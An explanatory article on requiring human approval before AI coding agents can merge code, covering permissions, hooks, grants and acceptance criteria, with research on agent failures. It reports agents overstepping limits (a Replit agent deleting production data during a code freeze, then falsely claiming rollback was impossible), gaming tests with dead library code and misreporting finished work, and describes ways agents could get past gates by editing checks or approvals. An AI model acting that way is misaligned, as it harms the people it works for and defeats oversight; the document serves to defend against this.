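# Human approval before AI agents can write to a code repository: when to withhold the permission, how, and what evidence should restore it

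## How a change enters a repository, and which permissions an agent can hold

An AI coding agent is a program, built on a large language model, that takes a task in plain words, reads the relevant code, edits files, runs tests and submits the result. Software teams keep their code in shared repositories with rules about who may change what, and a team that uses an agent has to decide what the agent may change. One option is to let the agent read all the code and propose any change, but to withhold permission to change the official copy until a named person has accepted evidence from a source other than the agent. This adds time to every change. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what that person can examine, how firmly the team can withhold the permission, and how often agents report work as finished when it isn't.

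### From a request to production

A repository stores a project's files and the history of changes to them. Most teams manage that history with a program called Git and host the repository on a platform such as GitHub, which adds accounts, permissions, discussion pages and automated tests.

Suppose a company runs a payments service whose database holds a table of 200 million payments. Support staff often look up all of one customer's payments, which is slow because the database reads the whole table each time. An index (a sorted list of customer numbers with pointers to the matching rows) would let the database go straight to that customer's payments, so an engineer asks an agent to add one. The team makes such changes through migrations rather than by typing commands into the live database. A migration is a script that is stored in the repository with the rest of the code and runs once against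 the database when the new version goes live.

The agent first reads the repository, to learn how the table is laid out and what earlier migrations look like. It then creates a branch, a separate line of work that starts as a copy of the main code and leaves the main branch untouched. On its branch it adds one file, whose working part is a single line:

`CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY payments_customer_idx ON payments (customer_id);`

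The agent saves this as a commit, a snapshot of the project with an author, a message and a pointer to the commit before it. Git computes a hash, usually 40 characters long, from the snapshot and these details. If anyone alters one letter of the file, or anything in an earlier commit, the hash changes. A hash therefore identifies one exact state of the code, unlike a description such as "the index change" or "the agent's branch".

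Next the agent pushes the branch (uploads its commits to GitHub) and opens a pull request, which is a request to add the change to the main code, on a page that shows how the two differ. The latest commit in the proposed change is called the head revision. If the agent pushes a correction, the new commit becomes the head revision, and any earlier reviews apply to a previous version of the code.

The pull request usually starts an automated test run. According to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*, the run typically searches for leftover to-do notes, checks formatting, and tests whether the new code works without breaking existing functions or connected services. For the migration, the run might build a small test database, apply the script to it, and try out the service.

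The main branch normally has branch protection, a set of rules that the platform enforces on anyone who tries to change the branch. The rules can require that every change arrive by pull request, that a given number of reviewers approve it, and that particular test runs, called required checks, pass before it is merged. GitHub also lets a team block any merge that would reduce test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, below a set percentage. Once the conditions are met, someone with permission merges the pull request. Git then combines its branch with the main code, and the migration becomes part of the official version.

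The live database does not change until deployment, when another system installs the merged code in production (the version that real customers use) and runs any migration that has not run before. At many companies a merge starts deployment automatically, so permission to merge there is in practice permission to change production.

Whether the change in this example is harmless depends on one word, `CONCURRENTLY`. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, the plain `CREATE INDEX` command lets programs read the table but blocks writes to it until the index is complete. On 200 million rows that could take many minutes, during which the service could not record payments. With `CONCURRENTLY`, the build takes longer but payments continue. On a test database with a few hundred rows, both versions finish almost immediately and pass the tests. An agent could therefore omit the word and accurately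 report "index added, all tests pass", even though running the command on the live database would interrupt payments.

### Seven permissions in order of consequence

"Access to the repository" covers several permissions that differ a great deal in what an agent can break with them.

| Permission | Damage it allows | What the team can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Private code or passwords leak | It can replace the passwords, but not recall a copy |
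| Propose | Reviewers lose time | It can close the request |
| Write to a working branch | The agent overwrites others' work there, or sets off runs that expose secrets | Usually the branch; never what a run has sent out |
| Approve | A bad change satisfies the approval rule | The approval, until the merge |
| Merge | Everyone builds on faulty code | The code, but not what the code has done since |
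| Change the protection rules | Any change can enter unchecked | The settings; it must hunt for what entered meanwhile |
| Deploy | Payments fail, or data disappears | The index; not the failed payments |

Teams grant read access freely because it doesn't let an agent change anything. But read access can expose secrets, since developers sometimes leave passwords and access keys in files, and Git keeps deleted files in its history. An agent that can also reach the internet can send these secrets outside the repository, for instance because a text it read contained an instruction to do so.

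Anyone with a GitHub account can usually propose a change to a public repository without write access, by copying the repository, changing the copy and opening a pull request from it. Reviewing these pull requests takes work, and that work has grown enough for GitHub to offer a way to limit it. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) describes a setting that lets maintainers cap the number of open pull requests from users without write access.

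An agent's push to a working branch doesn't change the main code by itself, but it can set off automated runs that may have access to credentials. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that the company therefore treats Copilot, its own coding agent, like an outside contributor, so the runs wait until a person clicks a button to approve them. The same notice introduces a setting that removes the wait, because the wait also delays the tests that would show whether the agent's work is any good. A team that removes the wait should first check which credentials its test scripts can reach, since the agent may be able to edit those scripts.

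An approval is a statement attached to a pull request. It does not change any code itself, and it affects whether the request can be merged only if a protection rule counts it. But if a team has turned on automatic merging, the last missing approval triggers the merge, so an agent that is allowed to approve other agents' pull requests can in effect merge them.

Merging is the first permission on the ladder that alters the code everyone else works from. Git keeps the old versions, so the team can reverse a merge with another commit, but this repairs only the repository. If the migration has already run, deleting its file leaves the index in the live database, and the team needs a second migration, with a single command, to drop it. A concurrent build that fails halfway also leaves behind an invalid index, which slows writes without speeding up lookups until somebody notices and drops it. If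 the migration had instead deleted a column of payment data, the team would have to restore the data from a backup and reconstruct whatever arrived after the backup was made.

The right to edit the protection rules is more dangerous than the right to merge. An agent that holds it can remove the approval requirement, merge its own change and put the requirement back, and the branch will look as well protected as before. Deployment comes last because it reaches customers directly, but the order is rough. An agent that can deploy only what people have already accepted is probably less dangerous than one that can rewrite the rules.

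Platforms do not always offer these permissions separately. GitHub's standard "write" role lets its holder push to unprotected branches, give approvals that count toward required reviews, and merge once the protection rules are satisfied. A team that gives an agent this role so that it can push a branch also lets it approve and merge, and only the protection rules then limit how the agent can change the main code.

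### One grant for one change

The policy covers write authority, the permission to change a protected branch, including by merging into it. Write authority is off by default. The agent may read, propose changes and push to working branches, but a gate, which is a rule enforced by a system outside the agent, blocks anything further until stated conditions are met. A person responsible for the decision examines the evidence and, if satisfied, issues a grant, which is a recorded permission for one stated action on one stated revision. For the index, the grant might allow the agent to merge the commit with a given hash into the main branch before six that evening. The grant ends when the agent merges or at six o'clock, whichever comes first, and the person can withdraw it sooner if they learn that the payments table is about to move to another server. Write authority is then off again, and the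 next migration needs its own grant. Approving changes and editing the protection rules are separate permissions, but the policy has little force if the agent holds either, since it could then meet the missing condition itself or delete it.

### How much code agents now write

Such a policy would have imposed little burden and had little effect while people typed most of the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, states that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company counts lines merged to production that it can trace to Claude. It considers the result conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

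Anthropic later reported a higher figure that is harder to interpret. The prospectus for its stock-market listing puts Claude's share of code contributions at over 90% in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define a contribution, and that the company warns that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code, so part of the rise since May may come from counting more kinds of code.

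Google has also attributed a growing share of its new code to AI, from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Both companies sell coding tools and benefit from reporting large numbers.

Agents started over 40% of all pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The share of agent pull requests merged within two weeks rose from 83% in February to 90% in September, while the share for requests without a detected agent stayed at about 86%, according to a Japanese report on the same survey, @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. The rise could be due to better code or lighter review, and these percentages aren't enough to tell which.

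Fiona Chen and James Stratton's Harvard University study of more than 700 software companies attributed 10.8% of merge requests (another name for pull requests) to agents as of March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. GitHub's own figure for that month was higher, at 17%. GitHub's survey also covers hobby projects and many brand-new repositories, which may explain some of the difference. Agents' share at an ordinary company is therefore probably well below their share at the companies that build agents, although six months of growth at GitHub's pace would have changed the Harvard figure too.

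These figures all measure who wrote or started a change, but don't show who accepted it. Google says its developers review the AI's code. Anthropic describes engineers who now direct and review the work instead of writing the code themselves, and says human review is already a bottleneck. As people write less of the code, their control over it depends more on deciding which changes to accept.

Teams can now buy a tool that makes that decision. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a public preview on 1 September in which Copilot can give approvals that count towards the required number, if an administrator allows it. The feature is off by default, but a team that keeps human sign-off is now choosing it over an available alternative.

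## How write authority is switched off and restored

A team can block an agent's merge at several points between the agent and the main branch. These points differ in what the agent would have to get past and in who could remove the block without being noticed. The weakest block is a sentence in the agent's instructions telling it not to merge. The strongest is to never give the agent a credential that could change the main branch, and to have a separate program make the change after a person approves it.

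### Five places to put the refusal

An instruction such as "never merge into main" goes into the agent's prompt or into a file like `AGENTS.md`, which coding agents read when they start work. It works only as long as the model follows it, and anyone who can edit the file can change it, sometimes including the agent. In July 2025, SaaStr, a company that runs events for software founders, was building an application with an agent on the coding platform Replit. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, recounts that SaaStr had repeatedly told the agent to observe a code freeze. On the ninth day of the project, the agent ran a migration on the live database that deleted the records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies. It then falsely reported that a rollback was impossible. The same credential opened both the development and production databases, so nothing outside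 the conversation enforced the freeze. Current models probably follow such instructions more reliably, but when one doesn't, the team still has no other safeguard. The instruction is worth writing anyway, since an agent told that it can't merge will waste less time trying.

Coding agents act by calling tools, which are functions for editing a file, running a command or contacting a server, and the software that runs the agent can also block a call before it executes. A permission prompt asks the person at the keyboard to confirm the call. A hook is a script that runs before the call and returns allow, ask or deny. Anthropic illustrates hooks for its coding agent, Claude Code, with an insurer's customer portal. The script allows releases to the development environment and usually asks the engineer before a release to staging, a rehearsal copy of the live system. It denies a release to production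 unless the company's change-management system holds an approved ticket for exactly that version. A further setting blocks the release if the script can't start or times out. Engineers call this failing closed, which means blocking an action when evidence is missing, out of date or unclear. When the agent runs unattended, nobody can answer an "ask", so Claude Code denies the call. Anthropic also suggests a hook that blocks edits to migration files until a change ticket exists, which would stop the agent in the payments example before it wrote any code.

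An engineer can switch off a hook kept in the project's own settings file by adding one entry to their local settings. Keeping the hook in managed settings, which the company's administrators control, prevents this, provided that the script is in a folder only administrators can write to. Even then, Anthropic lists ways around the example hook. The engineer can alter the environment the script runs in, which can change the script's result, even for production. The script also tells production from other environments by server name, and whoever adds a server picks its name, so somebody could call a production server `deploy-dev`. These gaps are mostly open to the engineer, but an agent that runs commands on the engineer's machine might find some of them too.

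A hook also runs only on the calls that its pattern matches. Anthropic's sample configuration for a regulated company attaches the script to the release tools and lets any command that begins with `git` run without a prompt, so a push straight to the main branch would never trigger the script. The obstacle to such a push is the sandbox that encloses the agent's shell commands, because it hides the engineer's login keys and removes the GitHub access token.

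An agent whose token grants only read permission can't push, whatever it reads or concludes. The platform checks the token on its own servers, and only someone who can issue or widen tokens can change the result. This protection fails when the token allows more than the task needs, as one with GitHub's standard write role would, or when the agent can obtain a second credential. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that, by default, everything in one run on GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated scripts, shares a single trust domain. An agent in such a run can reach authentication secrets that the team put there for other steps.

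The repository enforces branch rules, so they apply whichever tool or machine the agent uses. Administrators can edit the rules and exempt particular accounts. The rules fail if the agent's account is exempt, if another agent's approval counts as the required one, or if the agent can edit the rules. Standard branch rules are also too coarse to allow one specific commit, once, before a set time.

A separate service can enforce limits on write authority if it holds the only credential that can merge. Before merging a commit, the service looks up the grant and checks that it covers the commit and is currently valid. If either check fails, it refuses the merge. The team that runs the service can change it, and the agent has no reason to hold an account there. Anthropic recommends a similar check for deployment, where the production server should verify the change ticket itself, regardless of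 any hook's result. The safeguard fails if the agent can write to the records the service consults, or if an older account still has merge permission, because the agent could then bypass the service.

### A read-only agent and a separate writer

GitHub offers a version of this arrangement called Agentic Workflows, in which a team describes a task in plain language and an agent carries it out on GitHub Actions. The agent's job starts with read-only permissions. To change anything, the agent files a structured request, which GitHub calls a safe output, and a separate job that has write permission carries it out later. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, requires that the agent be unable to reach the write job's credentials through files, environment variables or the network. It also requires the system to reject invalid requests.

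In the payments example, the agent would commit its migration in a temporary copy of the repository and file a request to open a pull request. The system exports the commit as a patch, a file that lists the changed lines. A detection job can then pass the patch to an AI model with a security prompt and no write permission. A "fail" verdict ends the run before anything reaches the repository. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, this model looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. It would probably miss a non-malicious migration that would block payments for ten minutes.

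The write job then fetches the latest main branch, applies the patch on a new branch and opens the pull request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* explains that if somebody has meanwhile changed the same lines, the job starts the branch from the older version and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve. The pull request opens as a draft unless the team has configured otherwise, and the agent can't change that setting. By default, a pull request opened this way doesn't start the team's automated tests. If the branch rules require those tests, the merge stays blocked until the team sets up a trigger.

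GitHub's *Safe Outputs* does not require a person to approve writes. It states that configured outputs may merge pull requests automatically, though the merge output is still experimental, and that review depends on the configuration and any policy gates. The specification argues that manual approval gates create bottlenecks that defeat the purpose of automation, so a team that wants a human decision has to add it. GitHub describes how to do this with a protection rule in front of the write job, which then pauses until a designated reviewer approves. GitHub's infrastructure enforces the pause, outside any workflow logic that the agent could influence. The team can also have the waiting job call an outside approval system, and the write job does not run if the call fails or that system denies approval.

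An approval at this stage lets the write job open the pull request. It can't identify the commit to merge, because that commit won't exist until the job applies the patch and Git gives the result a new hash. Permission to merge therefore has to come later, on the pull request.

Some safe outputs would undo the policy if a team enabled them carelessly. One lets the agent submit reviews, including approvals unless the team restricts the review types. GitHub recommends allowing only comments. Another lets the agent post a pass or fail check, so if a branch rule requires that check, the agent supplies the evidence about its own work. Teams can also give the agent direct write permission, and the safe-output limits don't apply to those writes.

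### Why the agent's credentials must not reach the gate

A gate is made of ordinary files, settings and records. In the payments repository, these include the branch rules, the script that defines the test run, the `CODEOWNERS` file that lists whose approval each part of the code needs, and the record of the approval. An agent that can edit any of these can turn a refusal into an acceptance. It might do so without malice, because editing an unmet requirement is one way to get the index merged, or because it followed a hostile instruction in a bug report.

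The test script is the easiest to overlook. GitHub normally runs the version of the script in the proposed change, so an agent that can push to a working branch can rewrite a required check to pass on the pull request it is supposed to test. To prevent this, GitHub Agentic Workflows by default refuses any patch that touches `.github/` (where these scripts live), `CODEOWNERS`, or instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`. Migration folders aren't on the default list, so the payments team would have to rely on other rules for those. The product also loads an agent's plain-language instructions afresh at each run but applies changes to its permissions only after someone recompiles the workflow, so rewriting the instructions alone can't widen what the agent may do.

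Anthropic notes that its production hook is an effective gate only if the agent cannot write to the approval records. If the agent could mark its own change ticket as approved, the script would let the release through as designed. The same reasoning applies to the service that merges changes. It needs permission to merge and to read grants, but not to issue grants or edit the branch rules. With those limits, a fault in the service can at worst produce a bad merge, without weakening the gate for every later change.

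### The life of a grant

Each grant moves through a small set of states.

| State | What the agent can get done | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Read, propose, push to working branches | The agent requests a grant |
| Requested | The same | A person grants it, or the gate or the person refuses and the state returns to off |
| Granted | One merge of one commit | The merge, the deadline or a withdrawal |
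| Used | Nothing further under this grant | Final; write authority is off |
| Expired | Nothing further under this grant | Final; write authority is off |
| Withdrawn | Nothing further under this grant | Final; write authority is off |

UT Austin's slides describe a similar design. The approval record holds a fingerprint of the exact action, the approver's identity, an expiry time fifteen minutes after issue, and a random number that the system accepts only once. The short window leaves little time for anything to change between review and execution, but a reviewer who approves just before a meeting may have to approve again. For a merge that waits on other people, an end-of-day expiry is probably more practical.

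Suppose the agent asks to merge commit `7be03d1`, its index migration, into the main branch. The team requires migrations on large tables to pass the normal tests and to have a result from a trial on a full-size copy of the table while a script keeps recording payments. The tests have passed, but nobody has run the trial. The gate refuses the request, records that `7be03d1` has no trial result, and switches write authority back off. It doesn't need to interrupt anyone, because there is nothing yet for a person to judge.

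The refusal should tell the agent how to proceed. Anthropic advises explaining why an action was blocked and how to get approval, so that the agent can pass both on. In this case the agent can't reach the full-size copy, so it reports that it can't show the migration is safe, then stops. GitHub's safe outputs include a report where the agent can state which data it lacks and why it needs them. The system can turn that report into an issue for the team.

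A database engineer runs the trial, which takes forty minutes and doesn't hold up any payments. The agent repeats its request at two o'clock. The evidence is now complete, so the request goes to the decision owner, who accepts or refuses changes to the payments database. She reads the migration and the trial result, and gives the agent permission to merge until six.

At 2:20 the merge service confirms again that the head revision is still `7be03d1`, the deadline hasn't passed, and nobody has used or withdrawn the grant. It marks the grant as used before merging, so if it crashes between the two steps, the team has to request another grant. If it merged first, a crash could leave the grant usable after the merge. A new commit could still arrive just after the check, but GitHub's merge command accepts an expected hash and refuses to merge if the head revision has changed.

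If the service had been down until six, the grant would have expired. The agent would have needed a new one the next morning, even with unchanged code, because the database might have changed overnight. The decision owner could have withdrawn the grant any time before the merge, but not after it. If she had been on holiday, the request would have waited. UT Austin's slides warn against treating an unavailable operator as implied permission. An emergency route, if the team wants one, should require stronger proof of identity and a review afterwards.

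### One company's system of grants

MewDesign, which sells an AI design tool, has used single-use approvals of this kind in its development. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes five agent "loops", each of which starts when GitHub is in a certain state, does one kind of work, records the result and stops. Each loop reloads the facts from GitHub and the deployment systems instead of receiving messages from the other loops, so one agent's mistaken summary doesn't become the next agent's starting point.

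A six-part contract defines each loop. For the loop that releases code to a test environment, the trigger is a finished review with no open findings and no other release in progress. The context is what the loop must reload before acting, including the plan, the current revision and its test results. Its authority covers merging one approved revision and starting one test deployment. The verifier is the evidence it must collect afterwards to show that the intended version is running, the service is healthy and a simple user action works. The stop condition is met if the revision has changed, the approval is unclear or a check is missing. The write-back is a record of either the approval used and the evidence collected, or the reason the loop stopped.

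The contracts also state what each loop may not do.

| Loop | Work | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Issue Planner | Investigates an issue and writes a plan | Write the code, or approve its own plan |
| Approved Builder | Implements and tests the approved plan | Widen the scope, reuse an old approval, or merge release branches |
| Preview Guardian | Reviews the current revision | Silently rewrite unrelated branches or branches it doesn't own |
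| Test Release Controller | Merges an approved revision and releases it for testing | Deploy to production, or count an accepted request as a finished deployment |
| Master Reconciler | Updates the records after people have released to production | Merge into the production branch, or authorise a release |

People approve each plan and each test revision, and only they can merge to production and release. Agents may not carry out database migrations or change payment logic on their own, so the payments index at MewDesign would have needed human approval from the start.

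The software enforces some of these limits much more firmly than others. Code checks who gave each approval, which revision it covers, its exact wording, and whether a loop has already used it. It once rejected an approval because the comment contained extra text, and work began two hours later, after someone posted the exact phrase. Code also reads test results and the state of the running service. The company limits scope partly by withholding some tools from each loop, but other prohibitions exist only in written contracts that the agent is supposed to follow, the same kind of protection SaaStr had. Each loop marks an item before starting work so that other loops leave it alone, but two loops that check at the same moment could both go ahead. The production boundary depends on reserving merges for people, so someone who took over a human account could get past it.

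That last weakness may matter more than it seems, because MewDesign's agents write to GitHub through a person's account. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that GitHub's authorship data can't cleanly separate the person's text from the agents'. The approval check tests whether the comment came from a trusted account. If the agents' account is on the trusted list, an agent could write itself an approval that the check would accept. A separate account for the agents, without approval rights, would fix this with little effort.

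The company's audit found 50 records across 26 issues and pull requests, all of which the system created between 20 and 22 July 2026. Five pull requests reached a test lock, a record that ties a test release to one exact revision. Three of these reached the test environment, where the loop checked the running service to confirm the release rather than relying only on the reply to its deployment request. The other two stopped before the merge. For one of the three released pull requests, a later review led to a new revision, and the system discarded the earlier approval and test evidence. About an hour later, the Preview Guardian found that the new revision's test results still referred to an earlier state of the target branch, so it stopped instead of accepting them.

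This is a company's report on itself, without a control group. The system's main designer also extracted and analysed the records, which cover three days of work on one product. They show that agents can get real changes into a test environment under such rules, and that the rules blocked an outdated approval at least once. They can't show whether the rules improved the code or how much of people's time they took, which the company didn't measure. The audit also didn't measure attempts to get around the controls, so it can't show how often the weaker controls would have worked.

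## Writing acceptance criteria before the agent starts

Acceptance criteria are conditions that a team sets before work starts and that a change must meet to be accepted. The gate in the payments example blocked commit `7be03d1` because the team had already decided that a migration on a large table needs a trial on a full-size copy. If nobody had written that down, the gate would not have blocked the commit, and the decision owner would have had to think of the trial herself while looking at a finished pull request whose tests had all passed. Someone who writes the criteria after the work is done is likely to describe the code that already exists.

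### What a usable criterion contains

A usable criterion states:

- the behaviour that someone should observe
- the conditions in which to observe it
- the files and systems the change may touch
- the evidence the team requires
- who or what checks that evidence
- what the agent must do if it can't meet the criterion

Criteria for the same change can share one statement of the limits and one instruction for failure.

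Acceptance criteria should describe behaviour that can be observed without reading the code, such as how long a lookup takes. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) bases its tests on contracts that list expected outcomes, forbidden outcomes, earlier behaviour that must be preserved, and choices left to the implementer. The criteria for the index need a forbidden outcome because a migration that stops payments for ten minutes could still make lookups faster. They also need to state the table size to test on, since both forms of the index command behave alike on a few hundred rows.

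Limits are easy to leave out because a limit that everybody on the team knows hardly seems worth writing down. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) blurred or removed one kind of information at a time from 48 tasks and ran every version on 20 combinations of model and agent software. With an unclear goal, agents completed 57.2 percentage points fewer tasks than with full instructions. With unclear limits, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the limits fell by 73 points. Some of that fall was unavoidable, since half of these runs held agents to limits that nobody had told them about. But violations are harder to notice than a missing goal, because an agent that lacks a limit usually hands over finished work instead of stalling, as agents without a goal often do. Huang and colleagues also estimate that answering the questions agents asked would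 mostly help them finish tasks and leave most of the violations in place.

Someone or something other than the agent has to check its work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents, including current ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, chains of 20 requests in which each request built on the code from the one before. The agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Models asked whether a finished implementation was correct were right 53% of the time. Telling the agents only that an outside check had failed, then giving them one chance to repair the code, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, although the repairs also broke some tests that had passed before.

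Some conditions apply to every change, so the team should write them once, as standing requirements. In the payments repository, these are the normal tests, a person's review and, for large tables, the full-size trial. Each change also needs its own criteria, such as how long a payment may wait while this index builds.

### Two versions for the payments index

An engineer in a hurry might write "add the index and make sure tests pass". This doesn't specify what the index should achieve, and passing tests is already a standing requirement. The team's rule would still require a trial, but nobody would have defined which result counts as a failure. A better version could look like this, with figures the team would set for itself.

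| Criterion | Evidence, and who or what checks it | A failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| On a copy with 200 million payments, looking up one customer's payments takes under 200 milliseconds and uses the new index | Timings and the query plan (the database's account of how it ran the lookup); a database engineer | The agent indexes the wrong column, or speeds up lookups with a cache and leaves the index unused |
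| While the index builds under weekday load, the service records every payment within one second | The log of a script that makes payments during the trial; the database engineer | The agent omits `CONCURRENTLY` |
| Afterwards the index is valid and the rest of the database structure is the same | Listings from before and after the trial; a comparison script | The migration also drops an older index that the agent thought redundant |
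| If the build fails halfway, an on-call engineer can recover by following the comment in the migration | A build that the database engineer interrupts on the copy; an on-call engineer who didn't work on the change | The comment says to run the migration again, but the second run finds the broken index and skips the build |
| The pull request adds one migration file and changes nothing else | The list of changed files; a required check that the agent can't edit | The agent alters a test to make it pass |

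Two instructions apply to every criterion. The agent may read the repository and run the normal tests, but it may not connect to the full-size copy or the live database. If it can't meet a criterion, or can't show that it has, it leaves the pull request open, names the criterion and the missing evidence, and stops. It may suggest changes to the criteria but not make them.

All five failures could pass the normal tests on a small database. The second version catches them because it requires results from a realistic copy and a check of what else changed. It still covers only what its author thought of, and it omits disk space, for example. An index on 200 million rows can take up several gigabytes. If the live server has less free space than the copy's server, the build could fill the disk and stop payments after meeting every criterion in the trial. A reviewer might notice this, so the team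 should keep the review even when the criteria are good.

### When the tests pass and the request goes unmet

The unused index in the first row resembles a failure that Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) produced under controlled conditions in *Building to the Test*. They asked GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, using two models (Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5), to rebuild a data table from one of Microsoft's interface libraries in Angular, a different web framework from the original's. The instructions asked for a reusable library of parts that developers could combine in their own applications, and explicitly ruled out monolithic demos. A set of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour in a browser. A library displays nothing until an application uses it, so the tests ran against a demo application built on top.

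All the agents got the same task and the same original code to copy from. In one condition, they had no access to the tests. In another, they could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code, and their instructions said to use the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal". A third condition dropped that warning and some other guidance. Each model made three attempts per condition, for a total of 18 attempts across all models.

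| Condition | Tests passed, Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests passed, GPT-5.5 | Attempts with dead or absent library parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Access, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Access, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

The last column comes from an audit of four parts of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The researchers called a part dead if the library contained it but the demo used its own copy instead. They found 12 dead parts and 8 that had no working version in the library, all in attempts that scored 221 or 222.

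Ma and colleagues replaced the code in the dead parts with empty functions and reran the tests to confirm that those parts did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 attempt, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change broke 12 of the 29 tests in a Claude attempt whose demo used the library. In another GPT-5.5 attempt, the agent put everything into a single 1,758-line file, without any library, and still reported that it had implemented the table.

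The tests were sound, since a correct library would have passed all 222 and the agents couldn't read the test code. The written task required a reusable library, but no test checked for one, and the agents often delivered only what the tests could detect. A good acceptance criterion would have used the empty-function trick, requiring the sorting tests to fail if someone removes the library's sorting code. The query plan provides the same kind of check for the payments index, because it shows whether the lookup used the index.

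Hiding the tests wouldn't have solved the problem. Agents without access to them still wrote real libraries, but each library missed between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours because the agents' own tests didn't cover clicking and dragging. The warning may have helped Claude, which kept all its libraries in use when warned. It did little for GPT-5.5, whose only intact library with the warning came from the attempt that scored 161, in which the agent never ran the tests. With one task and three attempts per model in each condition, the experiment is too small to show how common the behaviour is, and newer models have since replaced both.

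### What maintainers refuse after the tests pass

A sound test suite can also miss faults that would lead an experienced reviewer to reject a change. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared automated tests with human review on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects that uses tests to grade each proposed fix. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four people from three of the projects who were maintainers, meaning they decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 agent pull requests covering 95 problems, without being told whether a person or an agent had written each one.

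The agents' changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which newer models have since superseded. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. After that adjustment, the agents' scores were on average 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader. Without it, the average gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the pull requests that pass the tests.

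The maintainers refused each change mainly because it didn't solve the problem or contained bugs, broke other code, or fell short of the project's standards for style and clarity. The share of changes that passed the tests rose from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but refusals for failing to solve the problem also rose, so the tests were failing to catch functional errors as well as untidy code.

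METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor would, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks. The 68% means that maintainers turned down about a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted. Missing context probably explains some of these rejections, but unwritten standards also seem to vary between reviewers.

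Writing those standards down helps even when no machine can check them. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build web interfaces, uses pass-or-fail criteria to decide whether an application is acceptable and assesses its look separately, by comparison with a reference example. Before any agent starts, two reviewers independently check that each criterion is clear, covers one thing and describes something observable, and a third settles their disagreements. A payments team that wants a "clear" recovery comment can also use a reference example. It can name an earlier migration whose comment was good enough and ask the on-call engineer whether the new one is at least as easy to follow.

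### Criteria the agent can't meet, or can't meet together

When a criterion is difficult, an agent may consider a solution that meets it and then settle for an easier one that doesn't. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies such cases. In one task, the agent had to use new data to repair failed fields in a record while preserving the good ones. It first planned to do so, then chose a simpler merge that could overwrite good fields. In its reasoning, it described the merge as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The solution failed two of 69 tests.

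Across 113 tasks, Wang and Zhang asked agents to report such choices before coding. Two other AI models sorted the reports by the agent's reason, and one of the researchers settled the cases where the models disagreed. The last column below applies each reason to the payments index.

| The agent's reason | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | How it could look for the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement can mean something else | 36 | 77 | Payments "continue" if they all arrive eventually |
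| Some situations won't arise | 22 | 95 | Nobody pays at night, when the migration will run |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 | Two seconds is fast enough for a lookup |
| Another requirement conflicts with it | 13 | 23 | Another rule about migrations rules out a concurrent build |

How the researchers asked made a difference. They told the agent it was advising the people who had written the task and might revise it, and asked where it had decided to depart from the text. They then told it that the text would not change and had it reconsider each departure. With GPT-5.6-Luna, this raised the share of tasks solved from 44% to 50% over four runs. In a single comparison run, asking directly, without the adviser role, brought no improvement. The adviser role was a pretence, and the researchers apologised for it in their next message. A team wouldn't need to pretend, because whoever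 wrote the criteria can honestly ask which of them should change.

The last row of the table can describe a real conflict. Suppose the payments team requires every migration to run inside a transaction, a group of commands that the database either completes or undoes as a whole. PostgreSQL can't run `CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY` inside a transaction, so the agent can't follow this rule without holding up payments. It could drop `CONCURRENTLY` and accept the delay, or run the migration outside a transaction and risk leaving a broken index. The second option is probably better, but the decision owner should make that choice and can write the exception into the criteria. The agent should quote both requirements, explain why they conflict, and stop.

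Contradictions like this arise easily when several people add rules at different times. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) confirmed 16 cases of conflicting instructions in such files. In one file, an instruction put new components in one folder, but the steps that followed created them in another.

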